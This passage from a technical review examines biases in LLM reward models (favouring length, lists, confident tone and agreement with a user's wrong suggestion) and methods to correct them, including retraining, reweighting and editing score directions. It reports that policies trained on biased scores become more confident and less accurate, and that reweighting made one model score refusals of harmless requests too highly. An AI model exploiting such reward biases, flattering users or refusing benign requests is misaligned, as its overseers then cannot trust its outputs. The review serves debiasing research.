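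*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from eight reward models with at most 8 billion parameters. All eight use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The main change was the training data, 26 million preference pairs that language models selected and partly relabelled, working from examples checked by people. The table compares some of these models with earlier ones and with a newer one trained on older data.

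| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
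| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Skywork's 2024 pairs (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

The best model in the series, an experimental release, was also trained on pairs discarded during selection, with their labels reversed. Its Hard accuracy is 3.4 points below its Normal accuracy, while the gap was 28.1 points for the 2024 Skywork model. Later work has not clearly surpassed the series. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the best scalar reward model on RM-Bench, with an average of 92.8% over the three splits.

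The last row of the table comes from Wang, Donoway and Murfet's *Patterning in Practice* (2026). They trained a new reward model on the pairs Skywork published in 2024, and its Hard accuracy was again below chance. Weighting some pairs more than others raised Hard accuracy to 56.6% but lowered Easy accuracy by 14 points. A recent reward model can therefore still have the bias seen in 2024 models if its training pairs date from then.

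### What five reward models penalise and reward

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models on a wider range of cues. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and one is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The table gives the main results. The first two columns show pair accuracy on school maths problems, and the third shows how far accuracy falls when only the correct answer sounds unsure. The last two show the share of questions on which the reward model preferred an answer the user had suggested.

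| Reward model | Correct answer as first written | Correct answer made verbose | Cost of hedging | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Allen Institute Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% | 99.6% |
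| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% | 89.3% |

**Length.** For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, Fein and colleagues drew answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until they had a correct one and a wrong one. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. They then had the same model expand the correct answers to an average of 477 words without changing the result. DeBERTa was at chance on the original pairs but picked the expanded correct answer 83.7% of the time, so it was mostly rewarding length. The four newer models picked the correct answer less often after it was expanded. The Allen Institute model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, which reduces its recovery from 62% of the possible gain to 12%.

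Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' penalty on long answers to overcorrection, because the developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for such answers. Some of the penalty may be deserved, since a small model that pads out a solution can introduce mistakes or confusion. The newer models also may not penalize length in general. On RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 97.0% when the correct answer is the more elaborate one (Easy) and 86.5% when it is the plainer one (Hard). GPT-4o wrote RM-Bench's long answers first and then shortened them, whereas the long GSM8K answers are padded versions of shorter ones.

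Length matters less among ordinary sampled answers than these rewrites suggest. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts and measured the correlation between score and length within each prompt. Its absolute value averaged only 0.10 across the five reward models.

**Hedging.** Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers to questions from four datasets and left the wrong answers unchanged. Accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

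The bias also affects pairs in which both answers are wrong and the better choice is the one that warns the user it may be wrong. Fein and colleagues compared hedged and plain versions of the same wrong answers, and the plain version won more often in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and dataset. A best-of-two system using a reward model with this bias would tend to choose the version without the warning.

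A reward model could reasonably favour confidence if it did so mainly when the confidence was warranted. To test this, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, then checked whether each reward model favoured higher labels on questions where it also ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of the five models and almost zero for DeBERTa.

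**Agreement with the user.** Fein and colleagues took only questions on which the reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the models switched to it in 24% to 63% of cases. In the February example, a reward model that correctly ranks 28 days above 29 could reverse its ranking of the same two answers once the user adds "I think it was 29".

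DeBERTa followed right and wrong suggestions about equally often. The Allen Institute model followed nearly every right suggestion but also more than half of the wrong ones, while Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B came closest to distinguishing the two. The test excludes questions that the reward model gets wrong without a suggestion, so uncertainty about the right answer is a less likely explanation for following wrong suggestions than it would be in an unfiltered test.

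**The order of options.** Fein and colleagues found that when a question contained a list of options, accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in that list. This is separate from the order of the two answers being compared, which does not affect a scalar reward model. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 points. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models favoured the first over the last.

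**Writing styles of particular models.** Language models have recognisable writing styles. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under each of ten language models, relative to the other nine, and correlated these relative probabilities with the reward scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, which when squared gives about 1% of the variation in score ranks. But every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size, positive or negative, with some of the ten language models, or 4% to 16% of the variation.

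This measurement is a weaker guide to best-of-two selection than the others because it pools answers to different prompts, whose scores have no common zero point. Two answers from the same model also share most of their style, so the bias should matter more when a system chooses between answers from different models, as Jiang and colleagues did in LLM-Blender.

### What the score measures when the question is missing

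In principle, judging an answer requires knowing the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models choose the best of several maths solutions with the original question, with no question, and with the question from a different problem. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

| Solutions and reward model | One answer, no selection | Own question | No question | Another question |
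|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 16, 1.5B reward model | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 16, 7B reward model | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, best of 8, 8B reward model | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

When the reward model chose among the Qwen solutions without being given the question, most of the small gain from selection remained. With the Llama solutions, 7.4 of the 10.4 points remained, so more than a quarter of the gain depended on the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues call the loss minor, which describes the Qwen results better than the Llama results.

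The reward models did use the question when it was there. Replacing it with a question from another problem removed the whole gain for Llama and most of it for the larger Qwen reward model. Changing only the numbers in the question also changed the scores a lot, especially on GSM8K, while deleting the question changed them less. Deleting all the working and leaving only the final result changed the scores more than any other deletion.

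Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that the reward models check whether a solution is consistent with itself and with whatever question they receive, rather than whether its reasoning solves the problem. A less severe reading is possible, because a worked solution usually reveals the question. Someone who reads only "28 days, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400" can guess most of the question about February 1900 and check the rule. Good scores without the question therefore don't prove that the reward model ignores correctness, but they do show that much of what separates high-scoring from low-scoring solutions is visible in the solutions alone. A fluent, well-ordered but mistaken solution can share many features of the high-scoring ones.

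The reward models that Xu, Dong and colleagues tested learned from solutions, or individual steps, labelled correct or incorrect, rather than from people's preferences, and the experiment covers only maths. Evidently, a reward model can rely on how a solution looks even when its training labels are based on correctness. Reward models trained on people's preferences, which the experiment did not include, should be at least as prone to this.

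### Where the preference comes from

Preference data lean towards certain styles. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier measurements in which the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 of Skywork's 2024 training pairs. When only one answer contained a list or similar structure, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

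The Bradley-Terry loss turns such a tendency into a bonus. Suppose a reward model can detect only whether an answer has a list, and adds an amount w to the score if it does. On pairs where one answer has a list, it predicts that annotators choose that answer with probability σ(w). If they do so 65.5% of the time, the average loss is

−0.655 log σ(w) − 0.345 log(1 − σ(w))

which is lowest when σ(w) = 0.655, so w = log(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64. The same calculation gives a bonus of 0.24 to 0.53 for being the longer answer. Nothing in the loss distinguishes a feature that makes an answer better from one that merely accompanies better answers.

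A real reward model detects many features at once, and the bonus for a list shrinks if other features already explain why annotators chose the answers with lists. But when one answer contains a subtle error, the model may detect few other differences between the two. If the plain, correct answer scores 0.5 higher on substance and the wrong answer has a list worth 0.64, the wrong answer comes out ahead by 0.14.

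Selection then exaggerates the bias. With a bonus of 0.64, the reward model correctly predicts that annotators choose the list about two times in three when the answers are otherwise equal. But a best-of-two system always takes the answer with the higher score, so it would choose the list every time. Even a reward model that predicts preferences perfectly can therefore lead to a style being selected far more consistently than people would select it. This may partly explain why models in the experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the more structured of two otherwise similar answers 89.5% of the time.

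Very few pairs are enough to create a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started from a dataset without lists. A reward model trained on it chose the version with a list in 51% of test pairs that were otherwise identical. Adding pairs in which the list always won raised this to 71.5% when the added pairs equalled 0.14% of the dataset (about 100 pairs at most), and to 77.5% when they equalled 0.7%. Since lists appeared nowhere else in the data, a list perfectly predicted the label. A large dataset would normally contain many counterexamples, so the result applies more to rare cues than to length, which varies in almost every pair.

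The preference for style comes partly from the annotators. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Language models that label data can favour longer answers even more strongly. When GPT-4 judged, the preferred answers averaged 325 words and the others 239. GPT-4 also favoured answers with emojis and links, but people did not.

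Annotators can judge length, tone and layout at a glance, but checking a fact takes work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured how much that work helps by having the same people label three comparable sets of pairs. When annotators had only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had information about the task and the qualities to look for, and 3.2 points when they had search engines, other language models and a detailed protocol as well. The average covers several benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from weaker style bias.

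Some of a reward model's biases come from the language model it is built on, which learned them from large amounts of text before anyone labeled a pair. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers traced the difference to the original language models. It persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

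Their subject was values, but the mechanism may extend to formatting. For the same prompt, the item that Gemma favoured most strongly relative to Llama was the marker that starts bold text. Results from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series also hint at this. Two of its 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same 26 million pairs, but the one built on Qwen3 scored 70.1% on RM-Bench's Hard split and the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 86.5%. The Llama version also scored higher on the Normal split, so not all of the difference concerns style.

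### When length and structure are quality

People often have good reasons to prefer the longer or better organised answer. A proof needs its steps, and instructions for assembling a shelf are easier to follow as a numbered list. If annotators favour these qualities, a reward model that gives them no weight predicts preferences less accurately and may also choose worse answers for users.

Some evidence supports this objection. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work on two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Part of the correlation between length and preference was therefore useful, at least for predicting what annotators want.

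Ordinary preference data can't show whether a reward model prefers style or substance, because longer answers may also contain more facts or come from better models. To isolate the effect of style, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took answers containing bold type, a list, an emoji or a link and deleted only that feature. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, scored the version with bold type higher in 95.5% of pairs and the version with a list higher in 68.5%, but the version with an emoji higher in only 15%. Content can't explain these differences, since the wording was the same.

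Length and jargon are harder to remove cleanly, because any rewrite may change other things. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature, to show whether the reward models' preferences match human ones.

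For structure, reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of pairs, so their preference for lists largely reproduced a human one. For jargon and vague claims, they differed on more than half. Averaged over the five features tested (structure, jargon, vagueness, length and flattery), a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Calling all of this "style bias" hides the difference between reproducing a common human preference and having one that people don't share.

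Agreement with people is not enough for a system that is supposed to return correct answers. Preferring a list is not a problem when both answers are equally correct, but it does harm when presentation outweighs an error. Testing for this requires pairs in which style favours the wrong answer. All nine comparisons in RM-Bench pair a correct answer with a wrong one, so a selector that picks the wrong one has made a mistake, however useful detail may be in general. The least clear-cut cases are in chat, where a summary of about 40 tokens is compared with a far longer answer into which GPT-4o inserted errors. A reader might reasonably get more from the longer answer if the error is small. That argument is much weaker in maths and code, where the 2024 Skywork model did worst.

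How often style and correctness conflict depends on the model that writes the answers. In RM-Bench's maths problems, GPT-4o's original correct and wrong solutions both averaged 720 tokens. In code, the correct ones averaged 664 and the wrong ones 658. Two answers from the same model are thus closer on average to the Normal split than to the Hard one, though individual pairs can still differ considerably in length or layout. As long as the wrong answer is no more likely than the correct one to have the favoured style, those differences lower pair accuracy towards 50% but not below it.

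## Can the preference for style be trained or edited out?

A developer can try to remove a style bias by choosing better preference pairs before training, changing what the reward model has to learn during training, or editing the finished model. Editing takes the least compute because it needs no retraining, but the largest measured gains have come from better pairs.

### Choosing and relabelling the pairs

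For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and cut them down to 26 million in two stages. The first stage covered about a million pairs. People labelled a small "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The team then repeated three steps eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
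2. They searched the unverified pool for pairs similar to the gold pairs that the model found hard. If the model gave the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, they fetched eight similar pairs. Otherwise they fetched 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a gold pair that the model got right with 95% confidence brought in only one.
3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and the team combined their verdicts.

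The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. If the best reward model from the first stage confidently agreed with a pair's existing label, the pipeline kept the pair as it was. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, also guided the selection. But agreement is a weak check for errors that the labels and the reward model share. A label that favours a list will pass if the reward model also favours lists, so the second stage depends on how well the first removed such biases.

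As a result, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split rose from 46.6% to 86.5%. Changing the loss function looks less promising. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared reward models built on Gemma 2 27B, and none of the variants with modified losses beat the original Skywork model on average across benchmarks, although this comparison covers only one model family.

Reweighting existing pairs costs much less than relabelling them. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's loss on the parts of RM-Bench, then set the weights to lower the loss on Hard pairs at the expense of Easy ones. A version with a separate target for each split in each of five categories raised Hard accuracy from 42.4% to 52.6% and lowered Easy accuracy from 87.6% to 82.0%. Accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points. That drop deserves at least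 as much attention as the gain on Hard pairs, because RM-Bench was used both to set the targets and to measure the result.

### Separate scores and altered answers

Another approach, ODIN (Chen et al., 2024), gives the reward model two output layers, each producing a score. Training teaches the two scores to predict the annotators' choices together, while pushing one to follow the answer's length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length score.

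*Reward Bias Substitution* collects mixed results for this design. In the original tests, language models trained with the remaining score did better than ones trained with an ordinary reward model, at the same answer length. But when Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) rebuilt ODIN for *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, the language model trained with it won 28% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 31%. Its answers were also shorter, at 206 tokens against 261, so this test, unlike the original ones, did not compare the models at the same answer length.

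Discarding the length score assumes that length never makes an answer better, which fails on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. Bu and colleagues keep the length score and train the model to learn how much weight to give it on each prompt. Their version won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with answers averaging 228 tokens. Balancing the lengths in the training pairs instead won 25% and lost 45%, and the answers shrank to 125 tokens. These are single training runs, and they test reinforcement learning rather than selection, but they suggest that a length correction should depend on the prompt.

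A developer can also write training pairs that separate style from content. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* uses pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. It reports less length bias in the reward model's scores and more concise answers from the language model trained on those scores. The developer has to know which cue to vary, though, and a rewrite meant to change only the style may also change the content.

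Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both problems in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, Crome, has a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The better version becomes the preferred answer in a new pair. To discourage the reward model from relying on anything else, they also put two existing answers under an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. If the question is about baking bread, two answers about February 1900 should score the same, even if one has a list.

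With d for the margin in a tied pair, the loss over the whole dataset is

loss = −Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where the first sum covers the original and rewritten pairs, the second covers the ties, and λ is 1 in the experiments. The second term is smallest when d = 0, so any difference in score between two irrelevant answers adds to the loss.

Crome raised the accuracy of a scalar reward model built on Gemma 2 9B from 79.1% to 85.5% on RewardBench, a general benchmark. RRM, an earlier method that also recombines prompts and answers, reached 83.5% but did better than Crome on difficult chat pairs (69.2% against 65.8%). When the reward models chose the best of four answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice on 28% of prompts and an ordinary reward model's on 14%, with ties on the rest. With 32 answers to choose from, the figures were 45% and 22%. These win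 rates are weaker evidence than a test of correctness would be, because GPT-4 itself tends to prefer longer answers.

A reward model trained on ties could also learn to give equal scores to irrelevant answers and still reward lists in relevant ones. Some of the training evidently carries over, because a version of Crome that reads both answers together was more accurate than its rivals under 21 of 23 kinds of rewording or added clutter.

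### Editing a finished reward model

The final layer of a scalar reward model usually computes the score as r = w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers the model computes at the last token, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If a direction in h represents length, removing it should also remove length's effect on the score.

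To find that direction, Fein and colleagues average h over long answers, subtract the average over short ones and scale the difference to length 1. Calling the result p, the edited list is

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

where α sets the strength and α = 1 removes the direction entirely. Putting h′ into the score gives

w·h′ + b = (w − α(w·p)p)·h + b

which shows that the edit amounts to changing the weights of the output layer. In the earlier example, a wrong answer won by 0.14 because a list worth 0.64 outweighed a 0.5 advantage in substance. If the edit removed only the list bonus, the correct answer would win by 0.5. But if the answers with lists used to find p were also better answers, p would point partly towards quality, and the edit would remove some of that too.

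Fein and colleagues tested the length edit in best-of-64 selection. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and five reward models chose among them on 807 problems not used to find p. Mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain came from the old DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four changed by at most 0.2 points and fell slightly on average. The edit had little to remove from these four, because the correlation between score and length within a problem was already 0.03 or less in absolute value. On general prompts from AlpacaEval, the edited version won slightly more than half of length-adjusted comparisons for four reward models, but only 46.2% for the Allen Institute's.

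Other biases are harder to remove this way. Removing a direction for agreement with the user made Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B follow fewer wrong suggestions on BigBench questions (16.0% instead of 36.5%). But it also followed far fewer right suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong (16.8% instead of 57.0%). Both kinds of agreement seem to lie along nearly the same direction. The right strength also varies between models. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence with α = 1, the correlation between a reward model's preferred confidence label and its correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B.

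Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) automate these decisions in *BIASREDUCER*. They train a small encoder to detect named attributes such as length, confidence and flattery in h, using rewritten answers to fix what each detector means. For each attribute they find the direction C in h that varies with it and change the output weights to

w′ = w − λ (w·C)/(C·C) C

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is the edit of Fein and colleagues with C scaled to length 1 and λ in place of α. The differences lie in how the method finds the direction and when it applies the edit. It picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by their influence on the scores, which requires no preference labels, and applies one edit or several.

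Applying several edits raised five reward models' mean accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split from 52.5% to 60.8%, with gains of 5.2 to 13.0 points. Retraining with a version of RRM reached 56.7%. The gain was 18.0 points on Chatbot Arena pairs in which style conflicts with the human choice. The main comparison leaves out RM-Bench's Easy split, so it can't rule out a new bias towards plain answers.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports results on all three splits for an edit deeper inside the model. The method identifies neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five cues: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and words shared with the prompt. It then fixes those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values for every answer. The table compares this edit with length calibration, a method by Huang and colleagues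 that estimates the usual score at each length and subtracts it.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B), original | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| GRM, neurons fixed | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX, original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

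Length calibration turned FsfairX's preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones, with little change in accuracy when the styles matched. Fixing neurons avoided that trade-off mainly because it changed so little. BiasReducer's gains on Hard are several times larger, but the two papers edited different reward models, and of the two methods, only fixing neurons has both Easy and Hard scores.

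### Why a correction across a dataset can miss the choice

Length calibration removes the relationship between score and length across a dataset, but a best-of-two system only compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt calls for short answers and another for long ones, and in each pair the longer answer scores 0.2 higher. The table shows two corrections, either of which brings the correlation between score and length across all four answers to zero.

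| | Original score | Subtract 4.05 on prompt 2 | Subtract 0.953 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, 100 words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Prompt 1, 200 words | 1.20 | 1.20 | −0.71 |
| Prompt 2, 500 words | 5.00 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Prompt 2, 600 words | 5.20 | 1.15 | −0.52 |
| Correlation with length | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

The first correction leaves both choices as they were, because it subtracts the same amount from both answers to a prompt. The second replaces a 0.2 advantage for the longer answer with a 0.75 advantage for the shorter one. Most of the original correlation came from the difference between the prompts, which never affects a choice. Length calibration treats that difference as length bias and penalizes the longer answer for it in every pair.

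The best-of-64 tests show this with real reward models. On AlpacaEval, length calibration cut the average size of the correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts, but raised it from 0.103 to 0.116 among answers to the same prompt. Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B went from slightly favoring longer answers (+0.088) to more strongly favoring shorter ones (−0.228). On GSM8K, calibration reduced how often the Allen Institute model chose a correct solution from 71.5% to 67.9%. *Reward Bias Substitution* and Fein and colleagues both report these results, but the two papers share authors and data, so they count as one experiment.

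### Where the selection pressure goes

Even if a correction works when comparing answers to the same prompt, the system still has to choose one of them. If length no longer affects the score, other features, including undesirable ones, decide more of the choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this effect.

The normal model used earlier for answers that differ by degrees can show how removing length from the score affects best-of-two selection. In this example, the score is the sum of length, confident tone and true quality, each with a standard deviation of 1, and tone is unrelated to the other two. On average, selection raises each feature by 0.564 standard deviations times its correlation with the score. The table gives the average rise in each feature before and after the edit.

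| | Quality, before | Quality, after | Confident tone, before | Confident tone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length unrelated to quality | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Length correlated with quality at 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the edit is worth making, although the system also selects more strongly for confidence. In the second, length was partly a sign of quality, so quality falls slightly while selection for confidence rises by about 40%. The two rows use the same edit and reward model but different answers.

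*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a related result for reinforcement learning by constructing four language models for which the same edit to the same reward model has different outcomes: a clean improvement, an improvement with a side effect, a switch to another bias, and a loss of quality. Scores on a fixed test set are identical in all four cases, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. This is because a fixed set contains no information about how length, tone and quality are correlated in a particular language model's answers.

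The paper's main experiment also used reinforcement learning, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. This method draws several answers to each prompt (here four) and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The score was the reward from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs of 600 steps.

| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
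|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at λ = 8 the model was wrong more often and more confident. Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the change. How often the model gave in to a user's objections did not change significantly.

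The paper's explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower, so training moves towards confident answers. The evidence for that shift is weaker than the evidence of harm. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of those came from falling accuracy and only 4 from rising confidence. The experiment did not test whether confidence had come to affect the score more, and it covered only one reward model and one language model. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is also wide, running from 29% to 52%. The result is a good reason to distrust a length penalty tested only on length, but it does not establish that the pressure taken off length shifted to confidence.

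### Do the other remedies escape it?

*Reward Bias Substitution* reviews 30 published remedies, including ODIN, Crome and the edit of Fein and colleagues. Five lowered true quality in at least one test, twelve improved it but were not tested on enough other features to rule out a new bias, and thirteen had too little evidence to judge. The paper's own tests of best-of-n selection measured length and quality but no other style cue, so bias substitution there remains a prediction.

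Reweighting is the clearest case among the remedies above. The version by Wang, Donoway and Murfet that raised accuracy on Hard pairs the most, to 56.6%, also lowered accuracy by 44 points on Easy pairs where the right response was to answer a harmless request. They traced the loss to training pairs that favoured a long, helpful answer over a short refusal. Reducing the weight of those pairs weakened the preference for length but also made the model score refusals too highly. They responded with the finer set of targets described earlier.

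Crome seems more likely to avoid this problem because it does not single out one cue to suppress. In best-of-n selection, it raised refusals of harmless prompts by only 0.1 to 0.7 points compared with an ordinary reward model. But refusals are only one feature, and nobody has reported how confident its chosen answers sound.

Data curation, which also targets no particular cue, leaves biases behind. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a separate audit of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B that changed one feature of an answer at a time while keeping its length the same. For 10 of 17 features, the reward model scored the changed answer higher although an LLM judge preferred the original. One of these features was a made-up quotation from a named official. The audit can't show whether curation created these preferences or merely failed to remove them.

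BiasReducer and the neuron method suppress several cues together, which prevents the most obvious cues from replacing one another, but cues missing from their lists could still act as substitutes. When Liu, Miao and colleagues used an edited reward model for best-of-n selection, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the chosen answers less wordy and less flattering, with similar quality. The edits could target both length and flattery. A test for substitution would have to compare the answers chosen before and after the edit on features the edits could not target, such as invented quotations.

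## Why can a selector with good benchmark scores still choose badly?

Developers usually check a selector by comparing its scores with known quality over many prompts and answers. Like the AUROC across all issues on SWE-Bench Verified, such a figure partly measures whether the selector can tell which prompts get good answers, which is no help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. A small example with quality and scores between 0 and 1 shows how far apart the two abilities can be:

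| | Quality | Score | Mean score for the prompt | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer A | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| Easy prompt, answer B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Hard prompt, answer A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.275 | −0.025 |
| Hard prompt, answer B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.275 | +0.025 |

Over the four answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.98. Yet the selector picks the worse answer to both prompts.

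The last two columns split each score into the mean for the prompt and a remainder. The mean cancels when the system compares two answers to the same prompt, so only the remainders affect the choice. The constant C(x), which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine, cancels for the same reason. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly separates the errors in a score into an offset shared by all answers to a prompt and an error that varies between answers.

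Like the score, an answer's quality can be split into the average for its prompt and the answer's difference from that average. The overall covariance between score and quality is the covariance between the prompt averages plus the covariance between the differences. When prompts vary a lot in difficulty, the covariance between the prompt averages makes up most of the total.

Recovery measures the choice itself. With Q for average quality over all prompts,

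recovery = (Q_selected − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

where Q_best is the result of always picking the better answer. In the example, random choice gives 0.5875, perfect choice 0.625 and the selector 0.55, so recovery is −100%. If answers are simply correct or wrong, the formula reduces to 2a − 1, where a is the pair accuracy over all mixed pairs.

### A judge with a correlation of 0.47

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this gap for LLM judges but didn't test scalar reward models. The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four ordinary answers each, three from Llama-3.3-70B and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with quality labels that came with the dataset.

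The correlation was 0.47 overall, which many developers would accept, but 0.27 within prompts. Recovery was 21.0%. GPT-5's top choice matched the best-labelled answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Differences among answers to the same prompt therefore contributed only about √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.06 to the overall correlation, and the prompt means contributed the other 0.41. A judge with the same prompt means would still have reached 0.41 if its scores varied randomly among answers to the same prompt, and only 0.63 if that variation tracked quality perfectly.

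The choice of candidates matters as much as the choice of metric. The dataset also has a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the ordinary answers apart. Recovery measured on easy candidates is therefore as misleading as the correlation.

Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

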